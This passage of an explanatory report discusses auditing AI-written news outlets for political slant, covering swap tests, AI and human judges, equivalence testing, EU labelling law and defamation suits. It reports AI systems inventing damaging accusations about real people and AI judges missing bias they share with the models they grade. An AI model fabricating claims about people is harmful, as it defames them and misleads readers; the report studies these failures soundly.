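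An auditor can learn more from a comparison that a person can read. For each event, the auditor lists the labels and facts that appear only in left-wing coverage or only in right-wing coverage, then counts how many of each the AI outlet used. An even split isn't always the right result. If one side's outlets ignored a court ruling, an article that mentions it will be better, even though it resembles the other side's coverage. The auditor should therefore check the facts before counting their use as slant, but can count labels such as "death tax" without that check.

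Results on one subject may not carry over to other models. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh found in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* that AI summaries of 20,344 articles leaned towards the Democrats, most strongly on gun control and healthcare. In the browser audit, guns were among the subjects on which summaries moved furthest to the right. The studies used different models, articles and measures, any of which could account for the disagreement.

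### From summaries to full articles

A summary has to follow one text, whereas an agent writing an article also decides what to include, whom to quote and where to begin. Few published studies have tested complete articles by news agents. The 2026 experiment that counted agents' citations scored accuracy and documentation but did not measure slant in the wording, and most other recent studies tested only summaries.

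*Left, Right, or Center* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) studies how instructions change the framing of news summaries. Nine models each summarised 1,000 news articles in about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) under four instructions: be faithful to the article, be centrist, lean left or lean right. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary as left, centre or right.

When the researchers asked for a centrist summary, every model's summaries were labelled "centre" at least 89% of the time. Instructions to take a side worked less reliably. Grok 4 produced a left-wing summary on request 95% of the time and a right-wing one 83% of the time. The figures were 89% and 61% for GPT-5, and 52% and 32% for DeepSeek V3.2. All nine models followed the left-wing instruction more often than the right-wing one. Most summaries that missed the requested slant were labelled "centre". The researchers call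 this center-collapse and attribute it to cautious safety training, but they didn't test that explanation.

The labels for the faithful summaries matched those of the original articles only 38% to 44% of the time. The models may have removed the original slant, but the labels could also be wrong. In a separate test on original articles, even the best of the nine models gave the correct label only 48% of the time, so a "centre" label isn't proof that an instruction to be neutral has worked.

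In *Fair or Framed*, Yoo and Shin (2025) examined 10,850 complete articles that seven models wrote on 31 political topics. The models worked from sets of ten interview statements by invented people, with between one and nine left-wing statements in each set and the rest right-wing. When the opinions were evenly split, on average only about 11% of the articles were neutral, and most models leaned left more often than right. But the system prompt described the model as a journalist with no obligation to be neutral, so the figure is weak evidence about an outlet that asks for neutrality.

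The quotations are more worrying, because the same prompt told the models not to distort them. In 33% to 38% of quotations, the model made a left-wing speaker sound right-wing or the reverse. GPT-4o did the scoring, and the researchers checked it against two human raters on only 150 articles, all on immigration and by one model. The seven models are also old. An auditor can easily repeat this check by comparing each quotation in a published article with the original statement in the production log.

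The most relevant new benchmark, *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), also tests answers to questions rather than articles. It tested four models, with web search available, on 3,135 prompts about news and politics. Journalists, policy specialists and intelligence professionals helped write the standards for neutrality, and an AI judge applied them. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 83.0% of the prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 on 82.2%, GPT-5.5 on 74.8% and Grok 4.3 on 70.1%. Among the failures with a clear direction, left-leaning answers outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 5 and 16 to one for the first three models, while Grok's leaned right by about four to one.

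Wilde and colleagues judge each answer against its question, so the same paragraph can be neutral in reply to one prompt and slanted in reply to another. News auditors could likewise judge an article against the material the agent received. Their standards also penalise overcorrection, in which a model rejects a loaded premise and swings to the opposite side. An agent might do the same when it rewrites a campaign's press release. Auditors can't apply the full rules, though, because the researchers' employer, Forum AI, keeps them private.

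### One passage, two parties

In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan swapped Donald Trump and Joe Biden in news articles and found consistent differences between the resulting summaries, including less emphasis on Trump. Real politicians have different records, though, so an invented politician makes a cleaner test.

Here is an invented source passage:

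> County commissioner Robin Ellery, a Democrat, charged the county $4,200 for a trip to a conference that the organisers had cancelled. Ellery says the hotel and airline refused refunds. The county auditor asked for receipts in March and has not received any.

The person testing the outlet gives this to the writing agent 100 times, then changes "Democrat" to "Republican" and runs it another 100 times. One of the Democratic versions reads:

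> A cancelled conference left Robin Ellery, a Democratic county commissioner, with $4,200 in travel costs that the hotel and airline would not refund. The county auditor has asked for receipts.

One of the Republican versions reads:

> Robin Ellery, a Republican county commissioner, charged taxpayers $4,200 for a conference that never took place. Ellery claims that the hotel and airline refused refunds. The county auditor is still waiting for receipts.

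In the Democratic version, Ellery's excuse becomes a fact, the county's bill becomes Ellery's misfortune and the missing receipts disappear. The Republican version keeps all the facts but adds "taxpayers" and "claims". The tester then counts the same features in all 200 texts:

| Feature | Democrat (100 runs) | Republican (100 runs) | Chance of a gap this large if party made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
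| Opens with the charge to the county | 58 | 66 | 24% |
| States the refusal of refunds as a fact | 22 | 13 | 9% |
| Uses "claims" or "insists" for Ellery | 18 | 31 | 3% |
| Omits that no receipts have arrived | 34 | 12 | 0.02% |
| Gives Ellery the last word | 21 | 17 | 47% |

With five features, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold is as high as 23%, so the tester should require each gap to pass a 1% threshold instead. The difference in verbs doesn't pass, although it would justify a larger test. The omission passes easily. A search for loaded words would miss the omission, because the sentence "The county auditor has asked for receipts" is true, calm and polite.

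One passage shows only how the agent handles one expenses story. The tester should repeat the swap on several dozen passages about different subjects, including some that flatter the politician and some, like the dam failure, in which a fair report has to convey that something terrible happened. If the agent drops the damaging fact more often for Democrats in most of the passages, the operator can't explain the pattern by the details of one case.

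## Choosing judges and sample sizes

The test of Robin Ellery's expenses story needed almost no judgement. Anyone can count how often "claims" appears in an article, or check whether it mentions the missing receipts, and get the same result. Auditors should count such features wherever they can. But some questions, such as whether a story harms a party or whether an article is fair overall, need a judge, and the answer can depend on which judge the auditor picks. The usual candidates are readers from opposing parties, trained coders and AI judges.

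### Readers from opposing parties

People with strong views tend to see balanced coverage as biased against their side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, after *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985). The researchers showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news about the September 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps, which Christian militiamen carried out after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut. The students rated the coverage's treatment of Israel from 1 (strongly biased against) to 9 (strongly biased in favour), with 5 meaning fair. The 68 pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9, and the 27 pro-Arab students gave it 6.7.

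The two groups also disagreed about what they had just watched. Pro-Israeli students estimated that 16% of the references to Israel were favourable and 57% unfavourable, while pro-Arab students put the figures at 42% and 26%. So the groups noticed or remembered different things, in addition to wanting coverage to reflect what each saw as the truth. Asking them for facts instead of opinions didn't remove the effect. Partisans who considered themselves better informed also perceived more bias, so choosing knowledgeable partisans as judges might make the problem worse.

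The effect doesn't always appear. In an earlier study, done after the 1980 election, Vallone and colleagues asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate articles about the race and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those readers felt strongly about either candidate. An auditor might therefore get more useful ratings from ordinary voters than from activists.

Complaints from both sides are not reliable evidence that coverage is balanced, though editors sometimes treat them that way. In the Beirut study, the average of the two partisan groups' ratings is 4.8, almost exactly fair, but the 49 students with neutral or mixed views gave 3.8, which is mildly biased against Israel. Those students could have been wrong too, but there is no particular reason to think the midpoint between two partisan groups is right. An auditor who uses partisan readers should report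 each side's ratings separately and include a third group with no strong views.

### When readers know that AI wrote the story

Readers also respond to what they are told about the author, and the evidence on AI labels is mixed. In *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), 180 Americans rated news articles that language models had rewritten, then rated them again after learning of the AI's involvement. The disclosure had no clear effect on perceived bias. Trust fell by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, although the paper's abstract reports a rise. The ratings may not be very informative, since another 45 people oddly gave the original articles high scores for both bias (5.0 out of 7) and trustworthiness (5.4).

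Two earlier experiments found that an AI label made an article seem less biased. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) gave 408 Americans, and then 789 others, an article with three arguments for gun regulation and three against. Everyone read the same text, but the byline named a human journalist, an AI called JAMIE, or both. The AI byline lowered perceived bias by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. The joint byline had no overall effect. The reduction came from people with negative or moderate views of AI, not from its enthusiasts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

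Those experiments took place in September and November 2022, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Participants also answered questions about the author's views, such as whether the author opposed gun regulations. People may doubt that a machine holds a view on guns but still think its article favours one side.

AI labels have more consistently reduced trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews earlier research, including a study in which readers trusted articles labelled as AI-generated less even though they judged them accurate and fair. In another study it reviews, people trusted AI news outlets less than trained journalists, especially for politics. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025), 2,011 Americans chose among news stories. Participants rated stories attributed to AI as negatively as stories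 from outlets on the other political side, both on trustworthiness and on willingness to read them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label on an article about universal basic income lowered its perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects.

These results can fit together because trust and perceived bias are different. In one experiment, *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* found that people trusted human journalists more but saw AI journalists as less biased. A reader could think an AI reporter is impartial but careless.

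An operator could therefore improve its score for perceived bias by changing only an article's byline. Information about the source can also count against it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, which persuaded people less if they had been warned that it was biased against their party. Outlets should label AI-written stories because readers are entitled to know, but an auditor should remove the label, the byline and the outlet's name before asking anyone to judge the text.

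### Trained coders and agreement beyond chance

Trained coders follow a codebook, a set of written rules with examples. For example, they might count a verb as loaded if it implies that the speaker is lying. They practise on articles outside the sample, then work separately, without seeing the outlet's name or each other's answers. Training reduces the influence of personal opinion but doesn't eliminate it, so an auditor should recruit coders from both sides of politics. If a left-leaning and a right-leaning coder agree that an article is slanted, that is better evidence than agreement between two coders who vote the same way.

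Coders will agree on some articles by luck, and the raw percentage of agreement hides this. Suppose two coders sort articles into "neutral" and "slanted". They agree on 80% of them, and each calls 70% neutral. If they had chosen at random at those rates, both would say "neutral" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both would say "slanted" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond that, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

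κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By a common rule of thumb, 0.52 is moderate.

The same 80% agreement can be much less reliable. If each coder calls 90% of articles neutral, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is about −0.11. Each coder has then flagged one article in ten as slanted, but the two have never flagged the same article. An auditor of an outlet with few slanted articles could report 80% agreement without having reliably identified any of them.

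Low agreement can mean that the coders are careless, the codebook is vague or the question has no clear answer. Before the main test, the auditor should have the coders discuss their disagreements on the practice articles to find out which. Adding more articles won't help if the coders disagree in a consistent direction, for example because one is always harsher on articles that criticise party A.

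Coders are also slow. Two people spending five minutes each on 1,000 articles would need about 167 hours, or four weeks' full-time work for one person. Coders should record their own verdict before they see an AI's, even though showing them the AI's first might save time. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people annotating news for bias saw the AI's verdict first. Some of them resisted it, including one who thought that an article about a Biden policy was only reporting facts. But in 52 instances they went along with the AI's analysis of tone and bias, and one wrote that it "follows what I feel and made sense to me". Such a comment doesn't show what the person would have decided alone.

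### AI judges and the same news coverage

AI judges are fast enough to read everything an outlet publishes. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that already labels articles from ten large publishers in near real time. This speed makes large samples practical but doesn't ensure that the labels are correct.

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, gave three models the same 22,066 articles that the BBC and the Guardian published between 2020 and 2024 on the Russia–Ukraine and Israel–Hamas wars. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of BERT (an older type of language model) trained to classify political text. Each model labelled every article left, centre or right. The table shows the results for coverage after the Israel–Hamas war began in October 2023.

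| Model | BBC: left | BBC: centre | BBC: right | Guardian: left | Guardian: centre | Guardian: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.6% | 42.2% | 46.2% | 33.3% | 21.2% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek | 49.0% | 34.5% | 16.5% | 68.6% | 20.0% | 11.4% |
| Gemini | 11.5% | 83.9% | 4.5% | 32.9% | 62.2% | 4.9% |

An operator with the BBC's output could choose BERT and report a lean to the right, DeepSeek and report a lean to the left, or Gemini and report neutrality. The gap between the BBC and the Guardian varied much less across the models. Measured as the right share minus the left share, the Guardian was to the left of the BBC by 22 points with BERT, 25 with DeepSeek and 21 with Gemini. This suggests that an auditor should use AI judges to compare an outlet with others, not to decide whether it is neutral.

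Comparisons over time were less reliable. After the war began, BERT classified fewer BBC articles as left-wing and more as right-wing, while DeepSeek did the opposite. The two models disagreed in the same way about the Guardian.

The study made disagreement more likely by giving Gemini and DeepSeek no definition of left, centre or right. The labels also fit much war reporting poorly. DeepSeek labelled a Guardian photo essay about the border between Finland and Russia as right-wing, while the other two models chose centre. All three models are old, and because no human coders checked the labels, the study can't show which judge was most accurate.

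Using newer models does not necessarily solve the problem. The best of the nine models that Kennedy and colleagues tested had a kappa of only 0.22 with AllSides' reference labels, yet most of the commercial models largely agreed with one another. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since they may have learned the same habits, such as choosing "centre" when in doubt.

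A model judging an outlet needs to read its articles rather than rely on what it remembers about the outlet. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, asked GPT-3.5 about outlets using the criteria of professional fact-checkers, then trained software to turn the answers into ratings. The method did better on popular and American outlets than on others. A model would remember very little about an AI outlet that launched a few months ago, and if it knew the outlet's name, it might repeat the operator's claims about it.

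### The Grokipedia audit

The July 2026 comparison of Grokipedia and Wikipedia handled several of these problems better. Its prompt included a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's neutral point of view. Vlahos and colleagues also picked four judges they expected to disagree. They chose Grok 4 because Grok writes Grokipedia, and Claude Opus 4.6 partly because Anthropic trains Claude to be politically even-handed. They added DeepSeek V4 Pro for a Chinese model's different view of geopolitics, and Mistral Medium 3.5 as a European model that earlier research had found mostly centrist.

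| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 points |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 points |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 points |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 points |

On average, the judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 30% of Wikipedia's as biased. All four judges rated Grokipedia's articles as biased more often than Wikipedia's, and this ranking is more dependable than the percentages. Without Claude on the panel, Grokipedia's average would have been 24%, so a single percentage of biased articles mostly reflects how strict the judges were.

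The judges rated Grokipedia as more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support gay rights. Wikipedia tilted towards politicians from parties that support gay rights and showed no significant tilt on economics.

Agreement between the judges was moderate at best. All four gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles. Weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, ranged from 0.36 to 0.62 for pairs of judges. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can cover the whole panel, was 0.40. The ratings were within one point of each other 88% of the time, but that is easy to achieve on a five-point scale with "neutral" in the middle. A judge that always answered "neutral" would be within one point of every rating except the two extremes.

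When the researchers reran a sample without the definition, most ratings stayed the same, and 94% kept the same direction (for the politician, against or neutral). But each judge rated each article only once in the main audit, so there is no baseline for how many ratings would have changed if the researchers had repeated the original prompt. An auditor should run a sample twice with the same prompt before testing any change to it.

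The judges also saw the politicians' names, which can sway a model's ratings. Replacing the names with placeholders would be hard in a biography but easier in an outlet's short news articles.

### When a model grades its own kind

Grok's low rating of Grokipedia is useful evidence because a judge biased towards its own writing should have rated it highly. However, Grok's ratings of the two encyclopedias differed the least of any judge's, which might reflect some leniency towards its own work or just a tendency to rate everything alike. Vlahos and colleagues had no human ratings to settle this.

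The more serious problem is a judge that misses the writing agent's bias because it shares it. Suppose the agent describes a policy in one party's preferred terms because those terms were more common in its training text. A judge trained on similar text may treat them as ordinary English and give the article full marks, so the outlet would get a high neutrality score despite the bias. Moj Kraj's neutrality score would have this weakness if similar models write and score its drafts. As with research agents, switching to another company's model helps only if that model has different biases.

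To test a judge for blind spots, an auditor can take 200 articles that coders from both sides consider fair, then edit 100 of them against party A and 100 against party B, using the same kinds of change: a loaded verb, a deleted reply, a damaging fact moved to the top. Suppose the judge catches 80 of the edits against A and 50 of those against B. If an outlet slants 30% of its articles against each party, that judge will flag 24% and 15%, a nine-point gap where none exists. The judge could also miss an outlet's heavier slant against B.

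### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose good judges review 50 articles about each of two parties and find slant against the party in 15 of each 50. Both rates are 30%, so the operator would probably announce that the outlet is neutral. But the margin of error on the difference is plus or minus 18 percentage points. If the outlet really slanted 35% of its articles against one party and 25% against the other, a test of this size would fail to find a significant difference about four times in five, so an operator who wanted a clean result could get one by testing only a few articles.

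An equivalence test starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance, and the outlet passes only if the data rule that out. The auditor calculates a 90% range for the gap and checks that all of it lies inside the margin. With 1,440 articles about each party and rates of 32% and 30%, the range runs from about −1 to 4.8 points, so the outlet passes with a margin of five points. If the rates were 33% and 30%, the range would reach 5.8 points and the outlet would fail.

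The number of articles needed for each party is

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ m²

where p is the share of articles the judges flag and m is the margin. The 1.645 keeps the chance of passing an outlet whose gap is as large as the margin to 5%. The 1.282 gives an outlet with no gap an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. The table uses a base rate of 30% and an outlet that publishes ten political stories a day, five about each party.

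| Margin | Articles about each party | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4,000 | 800 days |
| 5 points | 1,440 | 288 days |
| 10 points | 360 | 72 days |
| 15 points | 160 | 32 days |

Testing to a five-point margin therefore takes over nine months. An outlet that changes its prompt every ten days would go through about 29 versions in that time, so the result would not describe any one of them. Testing to a ten-point margin takes about ten weeks, but an outlet could slant 34% of its stories against one party and 26% against the other and still fall within the margin. Stories about the same scandal tend to resemble each other, so a real audit would need more articles than the table shows.

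The figures also hold only for an outlet with no slant. An outlet with a real gap of two points, which few readers would notice, would pass the five-point test only a little over half the time. An operator who fails narrowly can reasonably ask for a larger sample, provided the auditor agreed to the extension in advance and the test accounts for a second look at the data. Otherwise an operator could keep adding articles until the outlet passed.

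Swap tests are much faster because the auditor creates the articles. An agent could write 1,440 reports for each party in a day or two, using many different source passages and the same version of the system throughout. Testing story choice still requires counting published stories, which is slower.

Poor judges make equivalence tests easier to pass. Suppose a judge flags 70% of slanted articles but also 20% of fair ones. At an outlet that slants 35% of its articles against one party and 25% against the other, the judge will flag 37.5% and 32.5%, so a real gap of ten points shrinks to five. A judge that flipped a coin would, on average, find no gap at any outlet. Very lenient judges cause a similar problem. If a judge flags only 3% of the articles about one party and 6% of those about the other, it flags the second party's articles twice as often, but the difference is still well within a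 five-point margin. Auditors should therefore publish the judges' results on planted slant alongside the test. They should set the margin after seeing how often the judges flag articles in a trial sample, but before seeing any results by party.

### Approval from both sides

An auditor could instead define a fair article as one that readers from both parties consider fair. This avoids having an expert decide what neutral means and gives weight to the people the outlet says it serves. The survey in which Americans rated the slant of chatbots' answers used a similar method.

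The score should be the lower of the two parties' approval rates, not the average. An article that 90% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans call fair has the same 60% average as one that 60% of each party call fair, but only the second has majority support in both parties.

The hostile media effect will lower approval of even a good article on a subject like gun control. An auditor can allow for this by comparing the outlet with a reference. Suppose 62% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans approve of the outlet's articles, a gap of 14 points that looks like a lean to the left. If 70% of the same Democrats and 45% of the same Republicans approve of a news agency's reports on the same events, a gap of 25 points, the outlet is doing better than the agency at satisfying both parties. It could be doing so by leaving out facts that Republicans dislike, so the auditor should check the articles for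 omissions before giving the outlet credit.

The main weakness of approval as a standard is that readers can approve of an incomplete or false report. They can't see what an article omits, and a vague report that deaths "raise questions about oversight" might please everyone except the victims' families. Supporters of both parties can believe the same falsehood, or supporters of one party can reject an accurate report because it is unwelcome. Approval is better suited to disputes over values than to questions that evidence can answer.

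Feroz and Kunst's test of reframed headlines is the best evidence that wording can win over readers from the other side. But it covered only the headlines and subheadings of opinion pieces, and it measured readers' reactions, not whether the new framing was more accurate.

The simulated readers in that study, which had wrongly responded to the softened headlines, also misjudged the reframed ones. Three of the six models predicted that liberals would dislike the reframed headlines, but real liberals didn't. All six predicted that the reframing would work better on people who identified strongly with their party, and it didn't. The models apparently overestimate how partisan real partisans are, so cross-party approval has to come from people.

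## Who answers for the outlet when no editor reviews its stories

Even a good audit changes nothing unless somebody has to respond to it. At a newspaper that person is usually the editor, who decides what to publish, can explain those decisions, corrects mistakes and often shares legal liability with the publisher. These duties normally go together because someone in the newsroom reads each story before it comes out, but at an autonomous outlet they need not all fall to the same person.

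| | Redazione Zero | RuntimeWire | The Wire by Acutus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to publish | Software | The founder for some stories, software for others | Software and an unnamed user |
| Who can give the reason | An AI editor, after the fact | The founder, for the founder's own choices | Nobody readers can identify |
| Who rules on corrections | The publisher | The founder | Nobody readers can identify |
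| Who accepts responsibility | The publisher | The founder, on every byline | Nobody |

Without an editor, a named person can still take responsibility for an outlet's stories and correct its errors. Explaining why a story ran is harder, because that person may know no more about the decision than a reader does.

### Redazione Zero's corrections

Emilio Salmeri, the publisher of Redazione Zero, told Kahn, "The decisions are taken by the system; the consequences are borne by me." Only Salmeri can decide that a published article was wrong or should come down.

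The outlet promises to answer readers' challenges within 48 hours, and by October 2026 it had published four corrections, Abu-Fadel reports. One involved a misinterpreted fact-check. Either an agent misread somebody else's fact-check and the verifiers missed the mistake, or the verifiers made the mistake themselves.

An outlet that publishes few corrections may make few mistakes, or few people may report them. An auditor can find out which by checking a random sample of articles. Suppose an outlet has published 2,000 articles and four corrections, and the auditor finds errors in 10 of 200 articles. That implies about 100 faulty articles in all, with a plausible range of roughly 55 to 180. Even if only 55 are faulty, the outlet has corrected only about one in 14.

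Corrections also do little about slant. A reader can challenge a wrong figure, but if the outlet ignored a scandal, there is no article to correct. An operator who wants to be accountable for neutrality therefore has to accept complaints about omissions and answer them with publication rates. It would also help to publish rejected complaints, because a list of corrections alone won't reveal that the operator upheld half the complaints from one party's supporters and a tenth of those from the other's.

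### Signing every story

RuntimeWire's founder, Ryan Merket, signs everything the outlet publishes. Merket told Kahn that editorial responsibility begins before an article exists, with building the system and deciding what it may publish automatically, and that Merket is responsible for fixing unfair or badly sourced stories.

A byline normally tells readers who wrote an article and who will answer for it. Ryan Merket's byline at RuntimeWire reliably tells them only who will answer for it. The outlet published about 21 stories a day in the first 11 weeks for which figures exist. Merket would need an hour and 45 minutes a day to spend five minutes reading each story, and seven hours to spend 20 minutes checking the facts in each. A byline such as "Written by AI agents, published by Ryan Merket" would describe his role more accurately.

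People can also be responsible for an article that carries an AI's byline. In July 2026 the Italian daily Il Foglio published an open letter to President Sergio Mattarella signed by its AI. Il Foglio's *Notes to Mattarella on the relationship between journalism and AI* (2026) argues that the byline remains human, and the burden of truth with it. The byline on that article was not human, but the newspaper's editors would still have had to answer for any error in it.

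When nobody assigns responsibility in advance, it tends to fall on whoever is closest to the work. In a public statement, the journalist Jorge Rodriguez (2026) describes working on a project to develop tools for small newsrooms, with no editors overseeing it and no clear guidelines for reviewing content. Rodriguez accepts responsibility anyway, saying that a journalist should have applied personal standards whatever the environment. That is honourable, but a project that relies on personal standards has no safeguard when the person involved is less scrupulous or has no training in journalism.

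Acutus named nobody. We-News, an Italian site written by AI agents, gives its "editorial AI agents" invented names, specialisms and photographs, and only a note at the bottom of each article says they are artificial, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The newspaper without journalists*. The site also lists a company linked to an organisation registered in Hong Kong, and an editor-in-chief whose journalistic role is unclear. These names may not help much with a complaint, which requires a person who can be reached, is in a country whose courts can act, and has the power to change the article.

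Italy's Order of Journalists, which keeps the country's register of journalists, has complained about We-News to the regulator Agcom and the Ministry of Justice and asked them to consider seizing the site. It alleges that We-News has not registered with a court and has no editor-in-chief who belongs to the Order. The outcome may depend on the site's size, because a 2012 law exempts small online publications with little revenue from registration. An anonymous hobby project can therefore be legal in Italy even if a larger outlet run the same way would not be.

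### What European law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required operators to disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Act calls these operators "deployers", meaning anyone who uses an AI system in a professional capacity. It also applies to operators outside the EU when their system's output is used there, so an American outlet with European readers may have to comply.

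An operator can publish without the label only if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Under European Commission guidelines (2026), human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance, including at least a check of the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or similar body actually uses its power to approve, change or reject the text.

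Under the guidelines, an outlet can't earn the exemption through automated review, a spell-check, a cursory approval or merely having an editorial policy. Redazione Zero's charter and AI verifiers therefore don't qualify it, and Moj Kraj's neutrality score wouldn't qualify it either. *Journal Métro*, where an editor verifies every draft, would probably qualify if it published in Europe. Merket's byline would satisfy only the second condition, so the exemption would depend on what Merket did before approving each story. The hurried approvals at Acutus would probably not have met the first condition.

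Even an outlet with an editor loses the exemption for a story if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. The guidelines also treat an AI-written summary of a human-written article as a separate text. If an editor approves an article and the outlet's software then summarizes it for the morning email, the outlet has to label the email or have someone check the summary too.

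The label must be clear and reach readers by the time they first see the text. The guidelines give the start of an article as an example of where to put it, and rule out notices that people can easily miss, such as those in the terms of use. We-News's note at the foot of its articles looks inadequate by that standard. The identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility can go in the terms and conditions, provided people can find them easily.

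Some operators may believe they have more time than they do. The Digital Omnibus, an EU regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed several of the Act's deadlines, but the law firm Cobalt stresses that it did not change the August date for the transparency rules. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) identifies the one relevant concession, which gave companies whose generative systems were already on the market until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to their output. That duty falls on the companies that supply the systems. The Commission's web page on its code of practice describes the extra time more loosely, as if it also covered publishers' labels, but the guidelines limit it to machine-readable marking. The August and December dates have both passed.

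Independent experts wrote the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the Commission published on June 10. It offers an optional EU icon for labels, and signatories commit to maintaining policies for human review and for assigning editorial responsibility. Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures to claim the exemption. Regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, while other operators may face more requests for information, which could be reason enough for a small outlet to sign.

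The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, so an outlet with €40,000 in annual revenue would risk at most €1,200. Anyone can complain to the national authority, so an auditor who finds unlabelled AI articles can report them without waiting for an inspection.

Article 50(4) does not require neutrality, so an operator can lawfully publish one-sided coverage without the label if an editor has checked each article and somebody takes responsibility for it. A reader in the EU can infer from a label that the operator does not claim the exemption. A missing label is more ambiguous, because it could mean a person took responsibility for the text or the operator ignored the law.

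### Defamation when nobody read the story

If an outlet publishes a false and damaging statement about someone, the publisher is the obvious defendant in a defamation suit, whether a person or a machine wrote the statement. In the United States, though, the claimant must prove fault. A private individual generally has to show at least negligence. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth when publishing it.

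The actual malice test concerns a person's state of mind. If nobody at the outlet read the story, nobody knew it was false, so an operator could gain protection by not reading the stories. American courts have said that failing to investigate is not enough to prove actual malice, although deliberately avoiding the truth can be.

The most relevant court decision concerns a chatbot. In 2023 ChatGPT told Frederick Riehl, an editor who had asked it to summarise a lawsuit, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl soon established that the claim was invented, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025, for several independent reasons. Given the warnings about errors and what Riehl knew, a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice, and had suffered no harm.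 The judge also rejected the argument that releasing a system known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, because that would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it was.

A news outlet could rely on the last point but would struggle with the others. Its readers don't have the original document, and its articles are written to be believed. An outlet that promises zero hallucinations, as Acutus did, has a harder time arguing that its articles were never meant as statements of fact. A small notice saying that AI can make mistakes would probably help a news outlet less than it helped OpenAI.

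Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a claim closer to one an outlet could face. It sued Google in 2025, alleging that the AI summary above its search results falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other companies in the solar business. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts, and it is seeking at least $110 million. If it counts as a private figure, it would need to prove only negligence, and it alleges the specific financial harm that Walters lacked. News agents are also prone to the kind of error alleged here, because they can confuse which company was sued when they combine several reports.

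The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its AI had falsely linked Starbuck to the attack on the US Capitol and had continued to do so after a warning. Meta settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. Starbuck then sued Google over other alleged fabrications. A settlement sets no precedent, but the allegation about the warning matters to operators of AI outlets, because an operator who has been told that a story is false can no longer claim ignorance, particularly if the agents repeat the claim in a later story.

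In an Irish case involving automated news selection, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft and the website BNN Breaking after Microsoft's news portal, MSN, showed his photograph with a story about another broadcaster's trial for alleged sexual misconduct. An accurate article would not have prevented the mistake, because the photograph identified the wrong person.

By the end of 2025 none of these suits had reached a jury, so their implications for an autonomous outlet are partly guesswork. A private person whom an outlet falsely accuses of a crime seems to have the strongest case. That person could argue that a careful publisher would have had somebody read the accusation first, and the operator would have to explain why reading it was unreasonable. A politician would find it harder to win. Production logs could help, because they might show that a verifier flagged the passage and the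 outlet published it anyway, as Acutus apparently did with many of its articles. A court would have to decide whether a warning that no person saw counts as doubt on the publisher's part. Until a court decides this, operators have a reason to keep fewer logs, which would make their neutrality harder to audit.

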